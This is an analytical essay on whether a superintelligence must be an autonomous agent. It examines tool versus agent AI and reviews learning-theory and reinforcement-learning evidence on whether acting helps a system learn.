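# Must a Superintelligence Act in the World? How to Judge the Case for Agency

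## The claim to be judged and the terms it uses

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical kind of AI that would be far better than humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, whereas a chess program is better at only one. Some people who expect such a system imagine an adviser that people consult and then follow or ignore. Others imagine something closer to a workforce. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is in the second group. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) reports his vision of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", in which countless models use computers and the internet, finish weeks-long tasks without supervision and work with one another.

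The claim is that an ASI has to be an agent. It must act on its own, use software tools and physical equipment, plan over months or years, and improve by learning from the results of its actions. On this view, a system without these features would fall short of superintelligence however large it grew.

The argument runs roughly as follows. Human writing contains what people already know. To go beyond that, a system has to find things out by trying something and seeing what happens. Some of the answers lie in the physical world, where reasoning cannot replace measurement. Large discoveries take years of steps that depend on one another, so something has to keep track of the work throughout. Building better AI is itself work of this kind, so systems that can do it will get further and further ahead of systems that cannot. Yuan and Chua (2026) defend a recent version of this argument in *Situation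 Perception*. They argue that the path to ASI depends on a capacity to construct, revise and act within internal simulations of possible worlds, and they count active learning guided by objectives among its core components.

Several of these steps are plausible, but there are many of them, and the words "agent" and "acting" tend to change meaning from one step to the next.

### From route advice to a self-driving car

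A tool AI computes and reports answers or plans, and leaves every action to people. A navigation app, for example, works out the fastest route and shows it on a screen, and the person drives. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, coined the term with Google Maps as his example, according to LessWrong's *Tool AI*. In a passage that Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes at length, he explains that a tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action would do best on some measure, given the data. The tool then summarises the calculation for the user, while the agent carries out the action.

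An agent here is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions to reach a goal, as a self-driving car does. A language model becomes an agent when it works in a loop, acting and then using the results to decide what to do next. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes this change as a move from predicting an answer to selecting an intervention. In ReAct, an early example, a model alternates between reasoning, acting and reading what the environment sends back, and can revise its course each time.

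Autonomy is how far a system acts without a person directing or approving each step. A driverless taxi has much more autonomy than a car that needs the driver's approval before every lane change. An oracle is the most restricted kind of tool AI because it only answers questions, such as which bridge will be quicker at five o'clock. An app that redraws the route without being asked is still a tool AI but not quite an oracle.

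There are two main ways to train any of these systems. Pretraining teaches a model to predict a large body of existing data, most of it made by people. A route planner could learn this way from millions of recorded trips, by predicting the next turn each driver took. In reinforcement learning (RL), a system learns by trial and error from a reward signal. The planner would try routes and get more reward for earlier arrivals. A reward is called verifiable when an automatic check computes it, as a clock does here and a proof checker does in mathematics. Either kind of training may give the system a world model, an internal model that predicts what will happen, including the effects of an action. A good world model would predict the traffic jam that follows when an app sends ten thousand drivers down the same street.

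Grounding is the connection between a system's symbols or rewards and something outside them that can prove them wrong. The app's estimate of twenty minutes is grounded if the app receives the actual arrival time and corrects the estimate. Embodiment is having a physical body with sensors and moving parts, which the car has and the app lacks. The app can still have excellent grounding in traffic conditions through its users' phones, so an AI's need for grounding does not by itself show that it needs a body.

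### Agency comes in degrees

The app and the car make the difference look sharper than it is. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, decline to treat agency as something a system simply has or lacks. They list four characteristics that tend to raise it, particularly in combination:

- Underspecification is how far the system can accomplish a goal without concrete instructions on how to do so.
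- Directness of impact is how far its actions affect the world with no human in between.
- Goal-directedness is how far it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
- Long-term planning is how far it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions over a long horizon.

Their example is a literature review. With a search engine, the user types the queries, reads the papers, follows the bibliographies and writes the notes. A more agentic system takes the topic and does the searching itself, so the user no longer has to specify which papers matter, but also loses the ability to do so.

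The third characteristic includes the words "as if", so we can apply it without settling whether a machine really wants anything. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) similarly defines agency as observable behaviour that consistently steers outcomes toward a target despite obstacles.

In the journey across town, the app and the car both accept a destination without turn-by-turn instructions, minimise travel time, and plan about half an hour ahead. Of the characteristics on the list, they differ almost only in directness of impact, which Chan and colleagues place closest to autonomy. Autonomy on its own is a poor guide to agency, however. Many factory robots run with great autonomy, but they stay within the factory and affect only the product in front of them, and Chan and colleagues deny that they have agency.

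By contrast, a program that was told by its owner to make a taxi company profitable within three years, and then bought cars, set fares and hired mechanics, would rank high on all four characteristics. The strong claim about ASI is that superintelligence requires something like this program. Evidence that it requires something slightly more agentic than a navigation app is far from enough to establish this claim.

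In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) treats autonomy, generality and intelligence as distinct properties, and points out that a system can be general and still need constant human oversight. He counts agents that are competent but narrow and controllable as tool AI, although the definition above excludes them.

### Three claims in one sentence

"An ASI will be an agent" can express at least three different claims.

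The definitional claim is that the word "superintelligence" already means a kind of agent. The capability claim is that acting makes a system more capable. Its strong form is that no system can reach superintelligence without acting. The competition claim is that agents will win in markets and in war even if intelligence doesn't require agency, because people would rather have a job done than get advice on how to do it.

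Branwen's essay argues for both the capability claim and the competition claim, and keeps them separate. Other writers don't clearly distinguish them. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, for instance, explains the shift from tools to agents by saying that complex real-world tasks fundamentally require autonomous optimisation, which is a capability claim. It then adds that economic incentives favour systems that don't need constant micromanagement. This is a competition claim, and it could be true even if the capability claim were false.

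The difference matters for forecasting. Suppose the competition claim is true and the strong capability claim is false. The first ASI might then be an oracle in a laboratory, with agents following some months later because customers want them. "Will the first ASI be an agent?" and "Will most ASIs in use be agents?" would then have different answers. Similarly, an experiment in which acting halves the time a system needs to learn something supports the weak capability claim but leaves the strong one open, because a system that never acts might still learn it eventually.

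### Is an ASI an agent by definition?

The definitional claim is the easiest to deal with, since no experiment bears on it.

Some definitions of superintelligence include agency. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) defines its superintelligence level as one at which an agent surpasses ensembles of experts across every family of tasks, keeps accelerating its own improvement, and scores near the maximum for coordination and embodiment. By that standard, a bodiless oracle that answered every open question in physics would not be superintelligent. That is an acceptable use of the word, but it gives no reason to think such an oracle is impossible.

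The Legg-Hutter measure is a more serious case. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter distilled informal definitions by psychologists and AI researchers into a single definition of intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then formalized it mathematically.

In their framework an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. Their example is a game in which a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and keeps both coins after a correct guess. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation and the money is the reward. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one head, which wins half the time. If the coins turn out to be biased, an intelligent player notices and changes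 the guess. The score of an agent over all possible games of this general type is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- $\pi$ is the agent. Formally it is a rule that takes the whole history so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
- $\mu$ is one environment, a rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward. The goal sits inside $\mu$, because $\mu$ determines what earns reward.
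- $E$ is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect to collect in environment $\mu$, added up over all rounds.
- $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of that environment in the sum. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about a millionth. This is a version of Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses.
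- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence, the sum of all these weighted rewards.

The measure ranks simple cases sensibly. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, gets a very low score, because chess is a single, fairly complex environment and Deep Blue is useless in the others. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards does better. A learner that looks two steps ahead scores higher than one that looks only one step ahead, because in some environments an agent has to give up a small reward now to get a larger one later. In Legg and Hutter's example of a playground slide, the player has to forgo a small reward at the bottom to climb up and earn a larger one on the way down. AIXI, a theoretical agent, has the highest score. It considers every computable environment, weighs each by its simplicity and its fit with the history so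 far, and picks the action with the highest expected future reward. Nobody can run AIXI, because no program can compute $K$.

If this is what intelligence means, an ASI is certainly an agent, because the formula scores only a $\pi$, and every $\pi$ counts as an agent. But Legg and Hutter let $\pi$ be almost anything, including a program that prints the digits of a number or a human pushing buttons. The player in the coin game counts, even though it only guesses and has no influence over how the coins land. An oracle counts too, with strings of text as its actions. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, likewise describes a question-answering model that interacts with a persistent world as an agent whose actions are text. In this thin sense, the navigation app is as much an agent as the car. The definitional claim is therefore true, but nothing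 follows from it about tools, bodies or projects that last for years. A common mistake is to show that an ASI is an agent in the thin sense and then treat it as if it had to resemble the taxi manager.

A defender of the definition could reply that the sum includes environments in which actions change what happens next, and that a system that could only predict would do badly there. Legg and Hutter make this point against the C-Test, a rival test that asks for the missing items in a sequence. Success in the real world, they write, takes "more than an insightful spectator". A high score does require skill at steering events, but only because of which environments the test includes. If the test includes only passive environments, where outputs change nothing, the ideal is Solomonoff induction, a theoretical perfect predictor, instead of AIXI. Legg and Hutter show both pairings in a table. A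 system could also have the skill to act without using it, as when one that could run the taxi company only ever advises the person who does.

The measure has other problems. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that turning it into a practical test is not straightforward, and offer an approximation. The ranking of two agents can change with the choice of reference machine, the idealised computer that determines each program's length. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. We can set these objections aside here because a measure with different weights would still score only agents.

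Other definitions leave agency out. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect whose cognitive performance greatly exceeds that of humans in virtually all domains of interest. He also discusses oracles as one form such a system might take.

Genewein and colleagues give the most concrete definitions. They use AGI, artificial general intelligence, for a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. ASI, artificial superintelligence, has to be superhuman across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest, which excludes specialists such as the Go program AlphaGo. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, a total of hundreds of thousands of person-years. An ASI would reliably outperform them, in perhaps a tenth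 of the time or less. The comparison fixes the technology at 2010 because better technology makes people more capable, so the standard would otherwise keep rising. In the extreme case, the experts could build an ASI and let it do the work.

Legg and Hutter both co-wrote the report, and they do not treat their own measure as settling whether a superintelligence must be an agent. The report is inspired by the measure but does not apply it literally. It concludes that superhuman performance may not strictly require an agentic design, although the most impactful systems will probably be autonomous agents.

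If "virtually all tasks" includes physically running a hospital, an oracle fails the standard simply because it can't act physically. It is better to judge the cognitive product, meaning any information the system can hand over, such as a proof, a design, a diagnosis, or each day's instructions for the hospital's staff. An oracle could then pass or fail based on the quality of the information it provides.

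Lawmakers have divided along similar lines. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of a 2026 bill in the US Congress, defines ASI as a system that either matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or can plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity. Legisletter's *S. 2938*, a summary of a 2025 bill from Senator Josh Hawley, describes a programme to examine AI that runs for long stretches without human direction, equals or beats people at most kinds of thinking, and might rewrite itself to escape control. A brilliant oracle would meet the first test in the Sanders and Casar definition but might not fit the description in *S. 2938*. A forecaster should therefore read the wording of a question before thinking about the technology, because the wording may already settle whether a superintelligence has to act.

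### The premises to be tested

That leaves the capability claim, which rests on six premises.

1. **Acting helps a system learn.** The cleanest evidence would come from pairs of learners with the same amount of data and computing power, one of which chooses what to observe next while the other takes what it gets. A lasting advantage for the chooser would count in favour. It would count against the premise if the passive learner caught up as its records grew. If the advantage came only from choosing well among stored data, the premise would survive in a form that is no help to the larger claim, since a tool AI can do that too.

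2. **Superhuman skill must come from a system's own experience.** Support would come from fields in which imitation of human data levels off near the best humans and only trial and error goes further. A model that outdid everyone whose work it had learned from, with no training beyond pretraining, would be strong evidence against. RL on a sealed computer with a proof checker counts as experience, so success there supports this premise without showing that a system needs to act in the outside world.

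3. **Some problems need contact with the physical world.** Genewein and colleagues describe a possible "Embodied Bottleneck": if an ASI has to discover new concepts, it must check them against physical reality, and chemical reactions take as long as they take. The premise gains from any important problem on which existing data and simulation both run out. But the hands that run the experiment need not belong to the AI. If laboratory staff can carry out what an oracle proposes and lose little except time, the premise is true and does almost nothing for the case for agency.

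4. **Long projects need one persistent agent.** Researchers track an AI's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the AI completes at a stated success rate. A rising time horizon shows that agents can manage long projects, which is less than showing that nothing else can. A better test would set one continuous agent against a relay of short sessions that pass notes along, or against human managers who consult a tool at every step. If both alternatives broke down on work that takes a year, that would be real support.

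5. **No system that only answers can match one that acts.** The "must" in the original claim depends on this premise more than on any other, and it is a hard one to establish. Any number of victories by agents would leave it unproven, and a single counterexample would refute it. One candidate is the proposed "Scientist AI", which would explain observations without taking actions to influence the world. Short of that, one can compare the same model with and without the power to act, and have competent people carry out its advice in the second case. If the advised team is merely slower, the result bears mainly on the competition claim. If the answers themselves are worse, the capability claim gains.

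6. **Agents can improve AI itself.** Recursive self-improvement is AI helping to build better AI, which then helps more. Favourable evidence would be faster progress that researchers can trace to agents running research from start to finish, after allowing for growth in computing power. The premise would lose force if progress simply followed spending on chips, or if the help came mostly from systems in an answering role. Genewein and colleagues mention one such route that is plausibly open already: models that spend longer on their answers can produce better training data for their successors.

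## Testing whether acting helps a system learn

The fullest defence of the first premise is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Branwen expects agents to beat tools in the market, but he puts more weight on the argument that agents will also be better at inference, or drawing conclusions from data. He argues that this applies even to a system that only has to classify photographs or predict the effects of drugs, because learning involves many decisions. A system that is good at choosing actions can use the same skill to choose what to look at, how long to think and which data to collect next.

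### Choices inside and outside the machine

Branwen sorts these decisions by level, starting with those made inside the system. While a neural network computes a single answer, it can use attention, a standard mechanism in language models, to focus on some parts of the input more than others. It can also compute for longer on a harder question or retrieve information from an external memory.

During training, a learned rule can replace a fixed one for determining which examples come next and how strongly each error changes the network. A system can also select its data. A classifier trained on 99 photos of dogs and one of a cat will tend to label everything a dog, and it would do better if it could request more photos of cats. Methods that let a learner choose which examples to have labelled are called active learning. At the level of design, a program can search for a better architecture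 instead of leaving that to researchers. The system reaches the outside world only at the last level, where it might run an experiment or move a robot arm and learn from the result.

Branwen gives two main reasons why making these choices helps a system learn. First, a learner gains very little from most data points, because it can already predict them, but it may learn a great deal from one example from an unfamiliar region. Second, in tasks with many steps, the number of possible sequences grows so fast that random data almost never contain a success. A large collection of random arm movements would probably include no successful grip, so a system that studied only this collection could not learn to grip. An agent can instead take its best attempt so far, vary it and try again.

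Much of the research that Branwen cites concerns the inner levels. It is good evidence that attention and flexible computation make networks better, but a sealed oracle can have both. Its developers can also let software choose the training batches and the architecture, and the finished system will still only answer questions. The usual mistake in weighing this argument is to count evidence from every level as evidence for autonomy in the world. One way to avoid it is to consider how much of each benefit would remain if the system could only print text. All of the benefit of attention would remain, while the benefit of data selection would depend on whether the data already exist or someone has to go and get them. The outside world is the only level at which the system loses something by being unable to act, and even there people might run the experiment on its behalf.

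Evidence about attention is not evidence about robot arms, even though Branwen would rightly object that there is no sharp boundary between an algorithm and its environment. Google Maps, for instance, changes the traffic it predicts, because drivers follow its directions.

### An agent can always do nothing

Branwen also offers what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can do everything a tool can, because it can choose to only communicate. It therefore does as well as a tool when other actions are useless, and better when they are useful.

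Learning theory has a version of this argument. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) compares a passive learner, which receives labelled examples at random, with an active one that can request labels. The active learner can request labels for the same random examples and run the passive learner's algorithm on them, so it never needs more labels than the passive learner.

Branwen's proof assumes that the agent has enough data to discover where acting is useless, so that it can learn to stop. It also assumes that the agent has enough time to benefit from exploring. A system with a week to forecast an election may do worse if it spends four days experimenting with polling methods than if it reads the existing polls. Branwen also admits that agents are harder to build than tools, can take much more computing power to train, and may need either more or less data.

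These drawbacks matter because the proof assumes that the option to act has none. By the same reasoning, a hiker with a tent is never worse off than a hiker without one, which is true if the tent weighs nothing. The proof also shows only that agents are at least as good as tools, and Branwen acknowledges that someone could accept it and still think the two are equally intelligent. It doesn't establish how large any advantage is, so we need to look at particular problems.

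### Finding a cut-off with 10 questions or 3,000

Suppose a valve opens once the pressure reaches some level between 0 and 1, and a learner has to find this level to within 0.001. Each example consists of a pressure and a correct label, which is positive if the valve was open and negative if it was closed. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) uses the same mathematical problem, without the valve, to compare several ways of learning.

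A passive learner gets examples at random pressures. Let it take the smallest positive example as its cut-off. The answer is then off by more than 0.001 only if no example fell within the short stretch of length 0.001 just above the true cut-off. A single random example misses this stretch with probability 0.999, and $n$ examples all miss it with probability $0.999^n$. For 95% confidence, this has to be at most 5%:

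$$0.999^{n} \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}994$$

The learner thus needs about 3,000 labels. A cleverer passive learner could also use the largest negative example and guess halfway between the two, cutting the number to about 1,500. Zhu and colleagues estimate it to be on the order of 1,000, based on the average spacing between examples.

An active learner starts by asking about 0.5. If the valve is open at that pressure, the cut-off lies in the lower half, so the next question is about 0.25. Every answer halves the remaining interval, so after ten questions its length is 1/1,024. The advantage over random labels grows quickly with the precision required. Finding the cut-off to within a millionth takes 20 questions, but about three million random labels. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) describes the advantage in this example as an exponential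 speedup.

The value of the speedup depends on how long each label takes to produce. If a computer can produce labels by the million, the passive learner loses little time. If every label takes a day in the laboratory, the active learner finishes in ten days and the passive one in about eight years. The passive learner succeeds in both cases, so the example supports the claim that choosing makes learning faster, but not the claim that learning is impossible without it.

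How fast the learner finds the cut-off depends on which examples it gets, and it doesn't have to choose them itself. Zhu and colleagues point out that a teacher who already knows the cut-off can convey it with just two examples, one slightly below it and one slightly above. The student chooses nothing and still learns faster than the active learner.

There is no such teacher at the frontier of research, because nobody knows the answer. But a tool could print "try 0.5 next", and a technician could set the pressure and type in the result. Ten such exchanges would be enough. A stockpile of unlabelled examples works nearly as well. According to *Activized Learning* (2011), a learner with $m$ unlabelled examples needs only about $\log_2(m) + 1$ labels to do as well as a passive learner that has all $m$ labels. With 3,000 examples, that is about 13 labels.

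The cut-off problem also favours active learners more than most problems do. *Activized Learning* follows it with an example that looks almost as simple but is much subtler to analyse. If the valve opened only within a band of pressures 0.01 wide, somewhere between 0 and 1, every answer would be "closed" until the learner happened to hit the band, so it couldn't start halving. The search can take about 100 questions, and a narrower band would take more. Once the learner has found one pressure inside the band, halving quickly locates both edges. The advantage of asking questions therefore varies a lot even among problems with a single dial, and the comparison of ten against 3,000 comes from a very favourable case.

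### When more records do not help

For questions about cause and effect, a passive learner may be worse off than merely slow. Consider a drug that helps everyone a little. Severely ill patients recover 40% of the time with it and 30% without it. Mildly ill patients recover 90% of the time with it and 80% without it. A hospital has 100 patients of each kind. Its doctors prefer to give the drug to those who are sickest, so they treat 80 of the severe cases and 20 of the mild ones. On average, the records will look like this:

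| Patients | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 32 of 80 (40%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Mild | 18 of 20 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| All | 50 of 100 (50%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |

A learner that sees only the bottom row will conclude that the drug is harmful. In a randomised trial, a coin toss decides who gets the drug, so both groups contain equal shares of severe and mild cases. In the trial, 65% recover with the drug and 55% without it, which is the correct ten-point benefit.

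More records of the same kind would not help. Data from a million patients would only make the estimates of 50% and 70% more precise. This case is much stronger evidence for the value of acting than the valve was, because the passive learner never catches up.

There is a way out that requires no trial, however. If the hospital writes down how ill each patient was before treatment, a learner can calculate the recovery rate for each group separately and then average the two rates in the proportions found among all patients:

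$$P(\text{recovery} \mid do(\text{drug})) = \sum_{s} P(\text{recovery} \mid \text{drug}, s)\,P(s) = 0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.65$$

Here $s$ is the severity of the illness, and $do(\text{drug})$ means that someone gives the drug regardless of severity. The estimate from the raw records is wrong because it weights the severity levels by 0.8 and 0.2, their proportions among treated patients, instead of 0.5 and 0.5. The same calculation without the drug gives $0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.55$. So if the records include severity, we can calculate the drug's effect from them without running the trial.

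To correct the figures, the learner has to know which column it needs. If doctors also favoured younger patients and nobody recorded age, the corrected figures could still be wrong. Adjusting for the wrong column can also cause errors. A severity score from a week after treatment began would already reflect the drug's effect, so adjusting for it would hide part of the benefit. The trial is so valuable because it works without any of this knowledge. But doctors toss the coin and hand out the pills, so an AI system can get the right answer from their results without treating anyone itself.

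### Acting on other people's records

The hidden column causes a stranger problem when a system learns to act by imitating people. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains it with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is opens the right box every time. A model learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but leave out what the expert knew.

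The model makes flawless predictions when the expert chooses. It gives each box a 50% chance of being opened, and once the expert has opened one, it correctly predicts a prize. When the model chooses instead, it picks a box at random, say box 1. In all its records, whoever opened box 1 found a prize there, so it predicts a prize with certainty. It would have predicted the same for box 2. The true chance is 50%, because a random choice carries no information about where the prize is. The model treats its own action as if it were evidence from someone who knew where the prize was, an error Ortega and colleagues call a self-delusion.

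They then let a model play a game with five slot-machine arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. They model the expert as a slightly careless player who picks the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The imitator played three runs of twenty rounds without knowing which arm was best. It got stuck on a bad arm in two of the runs, and in one of these it chose that arm in 19 of the 20 rounds and won only five times.

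The model kept pulling arm 3 despite losing because it treated its own pulls as an expert's. An expert is six times as likely to pull arm 3 when arm 3 is best as when arm 1 is best, so each pull multiplied the odds favouring arm 3 over arm 1 by six. A loss on arm 3 is three times as likely if arm 1 is best, so each loss divided those odds by three. Each losing pull therefore doubled the odds in favour of arm 3.

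The remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions, like the coin toss in the drug trial. The model then learns only from the reward, not from the fact that it pulled the arm. With this change, the model pulled the best arm in at least eight of the last ten rounds in all three runs.

It is harder to train a model to do this from recordings alone. If an expert is available during training, the model can act first and the expert can then say what he or she would have done. But if the model picks a different box from the one in a recording, the recording can't show what would have happened next. Another recording that starts with the other box may come from a game in which the prize was somewhere else. Ortega and colleagues stress that a larger dataset doesn't solve this, and in 2021 they described it as an open problem. But they also expect the delusion to be negligible in many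 fields, because the observations often reveal what the expert knew, as they would if the box with the prize were transparent.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) describes a related failure. Developers can turn a predictor into an agent by asking which actions usually come before a good result, but this can fail if most of the records come from poor players. For example, a chess move might win for a master but usually lose for a beginner. If beginners supply most of the records, the predictor correctly predicts defeat after the move, and the agent avoids it.

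These results apply to tools as well as agents. An oracle that has only learned what happened to experts will give the same overconfident answer to someone who asks, "What will I find if I open box 1?" An adviser therefore has to distinguish between seeing an action and causing it just as much as an agent does. Genewein and colleagues list self-delusion among problems that might require major changes to how developers now train AI. They also note that newer models have improved to some degree on all of these problems, and they leave open whether any will eventually block progress.

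### Two learners with the same experience

*The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) reports a cleaner test than the calculations and toy games discussed so far. Its design comes from a 1963 experiment by Held and Hein, who linked two young animals so that both saw the same things but only one controlled where the pair went. Only the animal in control developed adequate vision.

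In the AI version, two identical programs learn to play Atari video games. The active one plays and learns from its own games. The passive one learns from the same data in the same order, but never plays during training. The researchers then test how well each plays. Across 57 games, the passive program generally failed to learn adequately, even though the data were clearly sufficient for the active one. After 100 million steps, the two would have chosen different moves in more than 75% of situations on average.

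In a stricter variant, both programs started out identical. Ostrovski and colleagues trained one program, copied it, and let the passive copy keep learning from games that the frozen original played. In all but the easiest games, the copy rapidly got worse, though one would expect it to stay about as good as it was.

Their explanation is that both programs sometimes overrate moves that rarely appear in the data. The active program then tries such a move, does badly and corrects its estimate of how good the move is. The passive program keeps its mistake because it learns from another player, who doesn't overrate the same move and so rarely tries it. Branwen predicted a similar problem for systems that learn from human records, because people avoid the most foolish mistakes and the records therefore don't show what happens after them.

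This is the kind of evidence the first premise needs, and it clearly supports it. But the experiment tests how well a program plays without having practised, not whether it would be worse at answering questions about the game. The result also depends on how varied the data are. When the active program made more random moves, the passive one came closer to matching it. Giving the passive program a larger store of past games also helped somewhat, although this mostly delayed its decline. Ostrovski and colleagues suspect that passive learning on Atari succeeded in earlier work because the dataset was larger, with 200 million steps of play compared with one million in their own. The failure may not carry over to language models, whose training data are far more varied than the games of a single player.

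### Learning to experiment by reading

If records can mislead about cause and effect, a system that has only read them might seem unable to learn how to find causes. The computer scientist Judea Pearl has argued that systems that just fit observed data can learn only associations. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, tested whether a system could nonetheless learn to do science by reading a textbook about earlier experiments.

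The simplest experiment uses five variables, A to E, some of which influence others. The pattern of influence changes every time. An expert program sets each variable in turn and observes what changes, then uses what it found to make a chosen variable as large as possible. The learner trains only by imitating recordings of this expert. In every recording, D has no effect on E, directly or indirectly. In the test, the learner can set the variables itself, and D is on the strongest path to E.

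The learner ran its own experiments, discovered the new connection and came close to the best possible score. Its choices were far closer to the expert's than to those of simple rules based on correlation. A larger version had ten variables, only five of which mattered each time. In that version, it also learned to experiment on the relevant five, including combinations it had never seen anyone test.

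Lampinen and colleagues then tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict the next word. They described objects that differed in colour, shape and texture, and the model had to experiment to find out which feature earned a reward. The prompt contained four worked examples, in which the rewarded feature was always one of the same two. The model could then solve cases in which the third feature earned the reward, but only when the examples included explanations or reasoning.

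Lampinen and colleagues reconcile this with Pearl's argument by arguing that passive data can include more than observations. A report of an experiment describes an intervention, even if the reader had no part in it. The internet is full of such reports, from clinical trials to accounts of fixing a bug by changing one line at a time. In the hospital example, a model that reads the published results of the randomized trial learns, without running the trial itself, that the drug raises recovery from 55% to 65%.

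The reply has limits. Published experiments cover only the questions that somebody thought worth asking, and a new question may need a new experiment. The learners in the study also had to intervene during the test, and they failed when they could only watch. The causal patterns were small and simple compared with anything in biology or economics. Lampinen and colleagues deny that passive learning is as good as active learning, and they expect systems with active training to develop more robust strategies. But their results do undermine the inference that, because someone must intervene to discover a new cause, a system must have intervened during its training to know how to do so.

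### Capable agents need a world model, but the reverse does not follow

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to achieve a sufficiently wide range of multi-step goals must have learned a world model, whatever its design or training. This is easy to misread as the converse, that only such agents can learn a world model.

The setting is an environment with a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe and eventually reach. Let $p$ be the true probability that a given action leads from one given state to another. A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ smaller goals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent's failure rate $\delta$ compares it with the best possible agent: with $\delta = 0.1$, it succeeds at least 90% as often on every goal. From the agent's choices alone, one can then work out an estimate $\hat{p}$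 that satisfies

$$|\hat{p} - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p\,(1-p)}{(1-\delta)(n-1)}}$$

If the true probability is 0.5 and $\delta$ is 0.1, an agent that can handle 101 steps must contain an estimate within about 0.075 of the truth. For 10,001 steps, the estimate must be within about 0.0075, so longer goals require a more accurate model.

The proof extracts the model by making the agent choose between two goals. Suppose a robot faces a door that opens on 70% of pushes. It can press a red button and try to have the door open on at most $k$ of the next 100 pushes, or press a green one and try for more than $k$. A competent robot switches from green to red when $k$ reaches around 70. Anyone who finds that switching point can infer the 70% figure from the robot's choices, even if its designers never built in a model of doors.

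Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent concerned only with the next step needs no world model. Their main theorem assumed an agent that never randomises and can observe its whole environment. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed both assumptions and showed that a smaller range of goals is enough.

So broad competence at long tasks implies a world model. The case for agency would need the converse, that a system can't acquire a good world model unless it is an agent. The theorem neither proves nor rules this out. A system might predict the effects of every action very accurately without taking any. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which cites the theorem, describes a language model trained to predict how an environment will respond to an agent. One of the paper's two approaches keeps this model separate from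 the agent that uses it.

In the experiment that accompanies the theorem, Richens and colleagues trained agents on records of random behaviour in an environment with 20 states and five actions. With longer records, the agents could achieve longer goals, and the models extracted from them became more accurate. The agents didn't choose which data they received. Although the records contained random actions, which made them more like a randomised trial than the hospital's files, the learner again didn't have to take those actions itself.

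Richens and colleagues add that an accurate world model is enough to work out good plans for any well-defined goal, with no further interaction. A tool could do this as well as an agent. Getting such a model is difficult because real environments are open-ended, complex and hard to predict. Where a system can't learn an adequate model in advance, they expect it will have to learn some things as it goes along, no faster than the environment responds.

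## Testing whether superhuman skill must come from a system's own experience

Lampinen and colleagues showed that a system can learn from text how to experiment. The second premise is that reading can make a system only about as skilled as the people who wrote the text, and that it has to learn anything beyond that from its own attempts. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) is the best-known defence of this view. David Silver led the development of the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton helped to found modern reinforcement learning.

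### Where human data and human judges stop

The argument begins with the supply of data. Silver and Sutton think that developers have used up, or will soon use up, most of the human data that could improve a strong system. Human data also doesn't contain theorems and technologies that nobody has discovered yet. Developers could generate artificial data, but a system that keeps improving would soon outgrow any fixed method of generating it. Experience keeps pace with the system. For example, a chess program that plays against itself faces a stronger opponent every time it improves.

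Silver and Sutton also wrote that progress from imitation alone was "demonstrably slowing". This was a claim about early 2025, so a forecaster should check it against current figures. The rest of their argument doesn't depend on it, but it has a gap, because text can contain the parts of a discovery that no single reader has put together. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson compared two sets of medical papers that hardly cited each other, and predicted that fish oil would help people with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder. The idea came from existing papers, but testing it required a trial, which later supported his prediction.

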